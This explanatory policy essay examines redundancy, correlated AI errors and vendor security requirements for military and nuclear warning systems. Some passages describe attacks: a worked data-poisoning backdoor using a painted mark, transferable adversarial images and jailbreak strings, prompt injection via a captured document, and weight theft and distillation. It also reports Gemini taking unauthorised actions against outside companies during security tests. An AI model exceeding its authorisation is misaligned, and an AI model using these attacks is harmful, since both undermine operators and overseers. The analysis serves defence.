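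The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates's account of what followed. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, was told by phone that 250 missiles were coming, and then that there were 2,200. He was a minute from calling President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that officers cancelled the alert because neither the radars nor the satellites showed an attack.

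In 1980, a fault in a component meant to improve reliability caused false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as real attack warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The first false alert, on 28 May, lasted only seconds, and the National Security Archive calls it a minor harbinger of those in June. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines.

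Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. This last clue was missing in 1979, when the screens agreed. Redundant displays help only if people know which of them share a source.

The procedures also wasted some of the redundancy. Strategic Air Command received data directly from some sensors as well as from NORAD, but its duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Having two independent sources therefore gave it no protection against a false alert. Afterwards, the command told the officer that, under most conditions, he should compare the sources before alerting the bombers.

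After the false alarm on 3 June, NORAD returned its main computers to the configuration they had that day to reproduce the fault. This led to another false alarm on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to its backup computer, which the Pentagon described as having completely different hardware and software, only after this alarm. A backup can't help while the organisation is still using the faulty system. In testimony, GAO (1985), Congress's auditor, blamed the false warnings on a faulty chip and lax test procedures. Both the 1979 and 6 June alarms came from tests that could affect the live network.

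In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, apparently because they had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the alarm. Physics Today notes that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. He also knew that a real American attack would probably involve far more than five missiles. He could therefore check the warning against a second sensor and against knowledge that the satellite system did not use. Accounts in which he alone prevented a nuclear war overstate his role, because he had no authority to launch missiles and the Soviet Union had organised its forces to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

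### What current proposals ask of AI in nuclear warning

US Strategic Command wants AI to speed up its work. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, quote its promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. This promise is broader than the November 2024 statement by American and Chinese leaders, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could abide by the 2024 statement while its president relied entirely on an AI's report of an attack.

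NORAD already combines data from more than 300 sensors through a program called Pathfinder. Data fusion can help if one sensor is noisy or broken, but it can also defeat the two-sensor rule. If satellites and radars each falsely indicate an attack on one day in 1,000, independently, both will do so on the same day once in a million days. If an AI program instead combines their data into a single assessment that is wrong on one day in 10,000, it is ten times more reliable than either sensor. But officers who rely on that assessment will get false alarms 100 times as often as officers who require both sensors to agree.

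Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, worry that China is moving in this direction. Chinese military researchers have published work on fusing sensor data to recognise missiles faster, and some analysts expect AI to distinguish real alarms from false ones. Richter and Tom infer from this that China probably lacks a strong two-sensor rule, but they concede that they can't be highly confident because its system is secret. A separate AI assessment for each type of sensor is one sign that would reassure them. A common standard could require these separate assessments and allow any fused verdict only as advice.

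Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to enter both warning and decision support, which they describe as tightly coupled. If a model misinterpreted the sensor data and also drafted the commander's briefing, the briefing would seem to confirm the mistake.

The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* recommends that nuclear states have manual procedures, spare communication channels and backup systems that run in parallel. It doesn't specify how reliable any of them should be.

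Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that states keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below a numerical limit, such as one in 10 million a year. They borrow the approach from civil nuclear regulators, who learned that simply requiring more backup systems did not address how likely each sequence of failures was. Their method is an event tree, which starts from a fault and multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails.

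Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI falsely reports an attack once in ten years, an automatic check misses one such report in 1,000, and operators miss one in 100. If the two checks fail independently, the chance that a false report gets past both is one in a million a year, ten times the limit. But if the reports that get past the automatic check are also the most convincing ones, and operators miss half of them, the chance is one in 20,000 a year, 500 times the limit.

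Nobody could confirm the true figure from experience. About 65 years of missile warning without an accidental launch show only that the risk was below roughly 5% a year, assuming it was the same every year. Saltini and Pan accept that event trees handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. An event tree would still be useful for comparing two designs and for finding the safeguard that the result depends on most, which in this example is the operator.

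### People as a redundant channel

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in a 1999 experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. Students using the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid noticed 97%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

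These results lower the estimate of how much reliability a human backup adds. Suppose the aid misses 5% of events and a person working alone misses 3%. If the person also missed only 3% of the events the aid missed, the pair would miss 0.15% of all events. If the person instead misses 41% of those events, the pair misses about 2%, hardly better than the person alone. The exact figures won't carry over to air-defence crews, because the participants were students with brief training. A follow-up study found that two-person crews did about as badly as individuals, which suggests that adding a second officer may not solve the problem.

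The US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles showed the same weakness in the 2003 Iraq war. In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the system for identifying friendly aircraft did not correct the error. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider view of the airspace. In April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

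The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. Almost a third of its warnings would be wrong, even though it classified 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly. The crews needed to know the proportion of false warnings to judge how much to trust each one.

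A person is a separate channel only if some of their information comes from outside the system they are checking. The command post officers in 1980 and the Patriot crews in 2003 all had the authority to disbelieve the computer. The officers could also check the sensor data directly and telephone NORAD, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had little information that hadn't come through the Patriot system.

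Redundant sensors don't always stop a false alarm from escalating. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that the officers on 3 June gave great weight to meaningless numbers when their own sensors showed no attack. They had concluded that the data were false, yet the Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post took off. The essay suggests that the officers followed the checklist over their own judgement, partly because it had no option for a display that nobody trusted. It adds that a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if an AI had generated the display and NORAD didn't know how.

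A common standard could therefore require that operators have access to the raw data, a minimum time to decide and a procedure for declaring the machine unreliable. It could also require tests of how many planted errors operators catch. Airports already run such tests by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. Because of the 1979 false alarm, these tests should not be run on a live nuclear warning network, but they could be run on an offline copy.

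AI might also help people doubt a warning. McDonnell and colleagues cite a proposal by Jaganath Sankaran for a system that would generate arguments that no nuclear launch is happening when everyone fears one. Such a system would be useful only if it used different data than the system that raised the alarm did. Its errors would also have to be rare enough that officers neither learned to ignore it nor were falsely reassured by it during a real attack.

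### Sagan's argument that redundancy can reduce safety

Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding redundancy can make a system more dangerous. In a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he described three ways this can happen.

An extra part can introduce a fault that disables the whole system. Something close to this happened at NORAD in 1980, when a line-checking message meant to confirm that warnings could get through generated false ones. Suppose each part fails 10% of the time on its own, but also has a 0.2% chance of bringing down the whole system. The system then fails 10.2% of the time with one part, 1.4% with two and 0.7% with three. A fourth part raises the failure rate to 0.8% because it adds more risk than it removes.

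People also put in less effort when they think somebody else is checking. If one inspector catches 90% of errors, two equally careful inspectors working independently should catch 99%. If each relaxes and catches only 65%, together they catch about 88%, which is worse than one careful inspector. Automation bias is a similar effect, in which people relax because they are relying on a machine.

Finally, organisations that feel safer may take more risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in 1986, managers took comfort from a second rubber seal behind the first in each booster joint, but the cold stiffened both. A commander might likewise send drones closer to civilians because they carry a run-time monitor, and the extra risk could cancel the safety that the monitor added.

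Todd La Porte and other Berkeley researchers took a more favourable view after studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that overlapping responsibilities helped people catch one another's mistakes. Hart and Goldwater similarly judged that in 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people corrected the computers. Sagan counters, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that the same false alarm might have ended worse during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test.

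Both views fit the events of 1980. The line-checking message caused the alarm because it was indistinguishable from a real warning. The separate sensors helped to end the alarm because they measured different things and reached the command posts by a different route. NORAD kept the check but changed its format, so it didn't have to give up redundancy.

Sagan explains how redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does. Airliners carry duplicate engines, computers and hydraulics, and their safety record suggests that the benefits can far outweigh the dangers. However, airlines can learn which backups work from decades of shared accident reports, and armed forces have nothing comparable for AI. Until they do, a common standard shouldn't prescribe a fixed number of channels for every system. It could require the vendor to list everything the channels share, test them together on the same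 inputs, and show that the whole system fails less often with the extra channel than without it. A clause that required three channels and nothing else would be easier to check, but a vendor could meet it with three copies of the same network.

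## Whether separate AI systems fail together

The proposal's common requirements can undermine its redundancy. They tend to make systems more alike, but redundancy protects against a mistake only if the systems don't all make it. The voting calculation used invented figures for how often systems fail together. In the 1980s, engineers measured how often separately written programs fail together, and researchers have recently begun to do the same for AI.

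### Twenty-seven programs for one missile-defence problem

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system follows the majority output. Its supporters expected teams that worked apart to make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

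Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of cases. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

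Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, not the specification. Having programmers work at two different universities did not prevent shared failures, which involved programs from both.

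Voting still improved reliability. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of cases on average, about 18 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one case in a million, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

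Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's leading advocate, and his former students rejected the result, calling the programming casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. In their own study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had examined 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and had also rejected independence. This is Knight and Leveson's account, but the NASA result makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to careless students.

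One part of the dispute bears directly on standards. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, partly so that a voter could compare the programs at several points. This detail also left the programmers less room to write different programs. Knight and Leveson specified only what the program had to do.

### Why hard inputs defeat different designs

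Two programs can fail together even if they were developed separately, because some inputs are harder than others. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the more difficulty varies between inputs, the more the rate of joint failure exceeds what would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Suppose 2% of scenes are foggy, and any newly built camera detector has a 50% chance of missing a vehicle in fog but never misses one in clear air. Each detector then misses 1% of vehicles overall. Two such detectors both miss 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of vehicles, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. In general, the joint failure rate equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in the failure rate between scenes, which in this example is 0.0001 + 0.0049.

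*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended this model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Suppose a radar replaces one of the cameras. It sees through fog but misses half the vehicles in a different 2% of scenes, where buildings clutter the picture. Each detector still misses 1% of vehicles, but they never miss the same one, as independent detectors sometimes would. In the formula, the variance in how difficult scenes are gives way to the covariance between their difficulty for the camera and for the radar, which can be negative, as it is here.

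Real sensors won't divide up the hard scenes so neatly. Littlewood and Miller also found no simple rule for choosing the best mix in a two-out-of-three vote without assumptions that nobody can check in practice. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concluded from earlier research that diversity clearly adds some reliability, but that experts disagree about how much, and that it is hard to say how reliable any particular diverse system is.

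### What language models get wrong together

The largest measurements of shared errors in AI come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have given about 13% and 33%.

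Two models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on the first set and 2.2 points more often on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the second set, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models.

These figures describe which wrong answer the models choose when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The latter matters more for a detector with only two possible answers, because two wrong detectors then always agree. A measure called error consistency partly addresses this. Two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually match in this way on 91%, they exceed the chance level by 9 of a possible 18 percentage points, so their error consistency is 0.5.

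Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A headquarters that has one model check another's report should expect the same bias.

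The main challenge comes from Jo, Garg and Raghavan's *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors*. When they adjusted for each question's difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When they used only OpenAI's models, any blind spot all those models shared looked like a hard question, so the correlation seemed to vanish. It reappeared as they added other companies' models.

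A shared failure is equally bad for a commander whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on why the models failed. If the question is hard, another vendor's model will probably get it wrong too, so the headquarters needs a different source of information. If the models learned the same mistake, a model trained on different data might help.

Later work suggests that the number of vendors is a poor guide to how independent models' errors are. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, and only 0.07 between frontier models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different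 small models making rough numerical estimates, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. Thirty such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, by the correction used earlier for video frames.

The overlap varies with the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found that five models' results on everyday calculations were partly correlated, at 0.38 to 0.65. In forecasting, which is closer to intelligence work, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions. The typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Those are older models, but if Goel and colleagues' trend has continued, newer ones are unlikely to differ more from one another. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies therefore don't give it eight independent opinions.

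### Image recognition and adversarial examples

Target detectors are image-recognition networks, and most public evidence about such networks comes from civilian photographs. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks of different designs made very similar mistakes, while people's mistakes overlapped with the networks' only slightly more than expected by chance. This supports having a human check, as long as the person can see the image.

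An enemy can also look for shared mistakes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on separate images. An enemy can therefore build a substitute detector, find a pattern that defeats it, and use that pattern against detectors the enemy has never examined.

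Yanpei Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that when an image is altered to fool one neural network, it is much easier to make other networks give some wrong answer than a specific wrong answer. An attacker hiding a tank can use any answer except "tank", but one trying to make a bus look like a missile launcher needs a specific mistake. They also found that specific mistakes carried over better when the attacker designed the image against several networks at once, so three detectors may not be three times as hard to fool as one.

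Language models have a similar weakness. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of text that also got past the safeguards of several commercial models, though rarely those of Claude 2.

Most of the image experiments altered pixels in a file. Fooling a detector with a pattern painted on a vehicle is harder because the pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. Radar and infrared detectors may also share fewer weaknesses with cameras than two camera detectors share with each other. Armed forces rarely publish how their detectors fail, so outsiders can't quantify how often two fielded ones would miss the same vehicle. The language-model results apply most directly to headquarters software that runs on the same commercial models. They are a good reason to test whether target detectors fail together, but they don't show how often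 that happens.

### When every ally picks the best model

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that each decision-maker can gain by adopting a shared algorithm while the group as a whole does worse.

Suppose two allied armies watch the same road. Detector X misses 5% of vehicles and detector Y misses 6%, so each army would choose X on its own. If both use X on similar images, about 5% of vehicles get past both armies. If one uses Y instead, and the two detectors' mistakes are independent, only 0.3% do. Neither army has a reason to buy Y unless someone considers the alliance as a whole.

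*Correlated Errors* includes a hiring simulation in which twenty employers each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the agreement between models was error.

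*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the danger is smaller than most of this literature suggests, and that an analogy with a single crop failing everywhere is not enough to establish it. The paper is about hiring, lending and criminal justice, but part of its defence of monoculture also holds for armed forces. Using the best model everywhere reduces the average number of mistakes, but it also changes their timing. A hundred wrong maintenance warnings that would be a nuisance if spread over a year could ground a fleet if they all came on the first morning of a war.

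### One contractor and four developers

Systems built separately can also fail together because of how people test them. In September 2026 Google confirmed that its Gemini model had taken unauthorised actions affecting three outside companies during security tests that May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that the contractor Irregular ran these tests, as well as those that led to incidents disclosed by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular confirmed that the breaches were all part of the same issue and said it had fixed the known problems on its side. Meta said its own case involved neither an escape from a secure test environment nor an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

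A buyer counting vendors would have counted four separate developers, but problems in one contractor's tests affected all four. The incidents don't show that the models have the same blind spots. Sharing a contractor also helped, because one firm could warn every developer and make the repairs. But if allies send all their systems to a single laboratory to keep the test images secret, they need a way to catch that laboratory's mistakes.

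### What a standard can safely make the same

Common interfaces do the least to make systems fail in the same way, and they make it cheaper to mix vendors. But every vendor would reproduce a mistake in the message format, and a format could be so detailed that it dictates the design, as in the UCLA study. States can limit both dangers by specifying only what passes between components and leaving their internal design to the vendors.

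Common tests can make failures more or less alike. A common test removes the faults it detects from every system. Knight and Leveson gave each program different acceptance cases because a common set might have filtered out the faults they wanted to study. But faults that the test misses can survive in every system, and vendors who tune their models to the same test may make those models more alike. Knight and Leveson also cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers. Allies could keep a common test method but use several sets of images and more than one laboratory.

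Common components increase the risk that separate systems fail together, because two products built on the same trained model will inherit most of its mistakes. *Correlated Errors* found that when a Meta model that handles images and the text model it was based on were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time. Neither company had announced any connection, so disclosure rules alone might miss such a pair.

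Common training data is probably the next greatest danger, because one mislabelled set of images can cause the same error in every vendor's system. There is less direct evidence for this, since companies seldom reveal what they train on. Szegedy's result also shows that systems trained on different images can still share weaknesses. Defence vendors may have to use the same images if only a few photographs of an enemy's new vehicle exist. States could agree on file formats and labelling rules without giving every vendor the same images, and could have separate teams label the scarce ones.

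### Requiring measured diversity

A clause that requires joint tests of the redundant systems is more useful than one that counts vendors, but testers have to count failures by the rule that combines the systems' reports. Suppose three detectors each miss 20 of 1,000 vehicles, and every pair has 10 misses in common. Those facts fit two very different cases:

| | Missed by all three | Missed by a two-out-of-three vote | Missed if any one report is enough |
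|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10 vehicles defeat all three | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Each pair misses a different 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The correlation between each pair is the same in both cases, but the voting system does better in the first, and the system that accepts any single report does better in the second.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or about 5%, so no vote among them could have solved those problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on about 2%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

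A clause might require a combined detector to miss at most 6 of 3,000 randomly chosen vehicles (the numbers are invented). Testers could then be 95% confident that a system that passed had a miss rate below 0.4%. The clause should also cap false alarms and require testers to compare the combination with its best member and to try every pattern that fools one member on the others. Since models may make more similar mistakes as they improve, testers would have to repeat the measurement after major updates.

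The comparison with the best member matters because diversity can reduce accuracy. If one detector fails 1% of the time and two others fail 10% of the time, a majority vote among the three fails 1.2% of the time even when their errors are independent. This may partly explain the result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right and the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. The paper attributes the vote's shortfall to correlated errors, since models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) chooses a set of models based on how their errors depend on one another as well as how accurate each one is.

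Development is the largest cost of N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that N independent programs cost about N times as much as one, although language models have made code much cheaper to write. But if one language model writes all the versions, the same misunderstandings may appear in all of them.

Measuring how often systems fail together is harder for some tasks than others. Chen's reported experiments cost about $270 because a computer could mark the answers. Testing a combined detector on 3,000 live encounters at four a day would take 750 days. Testing on recordings is easier, but a camera and a radar must have recorded the same scenes. Vendors would also have to let a buyer compare their failures with a competitor's. The results would also list the scenes that defeat every detector at once, which an enemy could exploit.

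Even well-funded testing can't show that systems fail independently at the reliability airliners need. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level, because it would take billions of hours of failure-free trials. Measured diversity can support a claim that a combination of systems fails less than once in a thousand uses, but it doesn't justify multiplying three such figures together to claim a failure rate of once in a billion.

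## Security requirements and the duties of vendors

An enemy can also make redundant systems fail together by compromising something they share, such as a supplier of training images. A common standard would need security requirements to prevent this. Most of these would apply to vendors, because companies usually develop the models on their own computers.

### What has to be protected

A vendor must protect five things. The training data are the examples a model learns from. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. The source code trains and runs the model. The supply chain consists of the chips, code libraries, labelled images and ready-made models that the vendor gets from other companies. The running system includes the model and its inputs, memory and tools.

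Many attacks on AI get past the defences used for ordinary software. In an ordinary software attack, someone exploits a programming mistake or steals a password. Engineers can correct the mistake and send every user the fix. Users can also check their program against the maker's digital signature to see whether anyone has altered it.

Poisoning means contaminating the training data so that the model learns something false. Suppose an attacker adds 50 pictures to a set of 100,000, each showing an armoured vehicle with a certain painted mark and the label "truck". The detector may learn to ignore armoured vehicles with that mark. An inspector who checks 1,000 random pictures has only about a 39% chance of seeing any of the 50, and the detector could still pass 299 trials with unmarked vehicles. It would also match its signed copy, because the vendor signed it after the poisoning.

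Tampering means altering part of a system after someone has checked it. Checking against a signed copy reveals altered weights or code. But a software agent also reads documents and instructions that change daily, and nobody can sign those in advance. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require vendors to report tampering with training data, prompts, safety filters and the programs that run tests.

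Theft of a model's weights does lasting damage because the company can't recall them. The thief can search without limit for inputs that fool the model, while a test might allow a simulated enemy only, say, 10,000 queries. Retraining may not help much, since an input that fools one network often fools another. An enemy can also copy much of a model without breaking in, by asking it many questions and training a second model on the answers. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) cites both model theft and this method, called distillation, as reasons to let AI companies share information about threats without breaking antitrust law.

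An adversary can deceive a model without access to its vendor, for example by painting a pattern on a vehicle or hiding a sentence in a captured document that an agent reads as an order. Ordinary programs usually keep instructions and data apart, but a language model receives both as text. Developers can make such attacks harder, but they have no patch that removes the weakness.

### Section 1513 of the US defence act

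Congress addressed these threats in Section 1513 of the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover weights, source code, training data, development methods and the software that evaluates a system's trustworthiness. The evaluation software needs protection because an attacker who alters it can get a bad model accepted.

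The listed risks include disloyal staff, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The list doesn't mention deceptive inputs separately, but it isn't exhaustive. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the neighbouring Section 1512 orders a security policy for the Pentagon's own AI and explicitly mentions jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards.

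Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. The most capable models should have protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks the US government uses for intelligence and military command.

Congress didn't want the Pentagon to start from nothing. As far as feasible, the framework must draw on the Special Publication 800 series, the security guidance of the US standards institute NIST. It must also extend existing Pentagon schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information. Crowell & Moring's *Finally, The CMMC Final Rule* (2025), by a law firm that advises contractors, describes three levels:

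| CMMC level | Requirements | Who assesses the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1, basic contract information | 17 from NIST | The contractor, every year |
| 2, controlled unclassified information | 110 from NIST | The contractor every year, or an outside assessor every three years |
| 3, the most valuable of that information | Level 2 plus 24 more | The Pentagon, every three years |

CMMC is a good base for AI security, since a thief who can't get into the network can't copy a model's weights. But its levels depend on what government information a company handles. A commercial model trained on a company's own data may contain no such information, so its weights could fall outside the scheme even if the Pentagon relies on them. A vendor could also meet all 110 requirements while training on poisoned images from a public website. The new framework would therefore have to widen the scope of CMMC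 and add requirements.

Vendors will have no duties under the framework until the Pentagon changes its procurement regulations, known as DFARS, or takes similar action. The new rules must fit each company's role, so a company that only hosts a model shouldn't have to meet rules for training one. The Secretary of Defense must also weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the benefit of better security. This is reasonable, because fielding a useful system late can lead to deaths. But officials can easily see a three-month delay and can't see a theft that the rules prevented, so their comparison will probably favour lighter rules unless they seriously estimate the losses from theft.

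The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the framework or the matching procurement rule by December 2026. Congress set no deadline for either. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that Section 1513 requires only a status update to Congress, due on 16 June 2026. The firm adds that CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020. CMMC reached contracts in November 2025, almost six years later. At that pace, the AI requirements would reach contracts in late 2031.

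### The Pentagon's software instruction and European baselines

The Pentagon has moved faster on software written with AI. Its instruction "Accelerated Mission Software", described by the government technology news site MeriTalk, took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, review it as rigorously as human-written code, and get human approval for any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Developers may put non-public Pentagon information only into approved AI tools on the Pentagon's own systems.

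For proprietary software, developers may use only AI services built according to the Pentagon's guide on AI cybersecurity risk. The vendors of these services must guarantee by contract that they won't share government data or train public models on it, and must let designated officials audit how developers use the services.

The instruction also requires a record of the models, versions and important datasets used to write or test each program. This record would show whether two supposedly independent flight programs came from the same language model. But developers must also look for existing software to reuse before they write new code, so a buyer of redundant systems would need to check for shared components too.

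Britain and Europe have a civil baseline that defence buyers could cite. The British government issued a voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, the same year. Its 13 principles include securing the supply chain, monitoring a system's behaviour and disposing safely of old models. A defence vendor has to follow them only if a contract requires it. Britain's counterpart to CMMC, Defence Cyber Certification, assesses a supplier's organisation and not the AI it sells. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act both exclude products made exclusively for defence.

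### How the Pentagon enforces a common clause

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that armed forces should settle vendors' duties before inviting bids, by writing requirements that are explicit, testable and fit for a contract. It recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test protocols, so that vendors could design for these requirements instead of making expensive changes later. The study draws on policy documents, interviews and a closed workshop. How the states that are speeding up their purchases carry out their promises on responsible AI was hard to establish, so the study's expected benefits are still predictions.

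In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates that show how a common clause can work. They carry out a presidential order against "woke AI" that requires language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that one attachment helps officials choose which documents to demand, a second provides wording for the invitation to bid, and a third for the contract.

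If an output seems to break the rules, the Pentagon can send the vendor a written notice. MeriTalk reports that the vendor then has 15 business days to respond. Compliance is a material term, one important enough that the Pentagon can act against a vendor that breaks it. The White House rules behind the templates call for terms that let an agency end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct the fault.

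A security standard could use the same procedure, but it would need more specific requirements. Two officials should agree on whether a vendor encrypted its weights, but they could disagree on whether an answer is "truth-seeking", because that term has no pass mark. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports a concern that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly. The time limit would also have to be shorter, because three weeks may be acceptable for a slanted answer but is far too long for a stolen model. The White House rules don't apply to national security systems, and it's unclear whether the Pentagon's templates do.

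### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 29 September 2026 that would set much shorter deadlines. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. To be covered, a company must also have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

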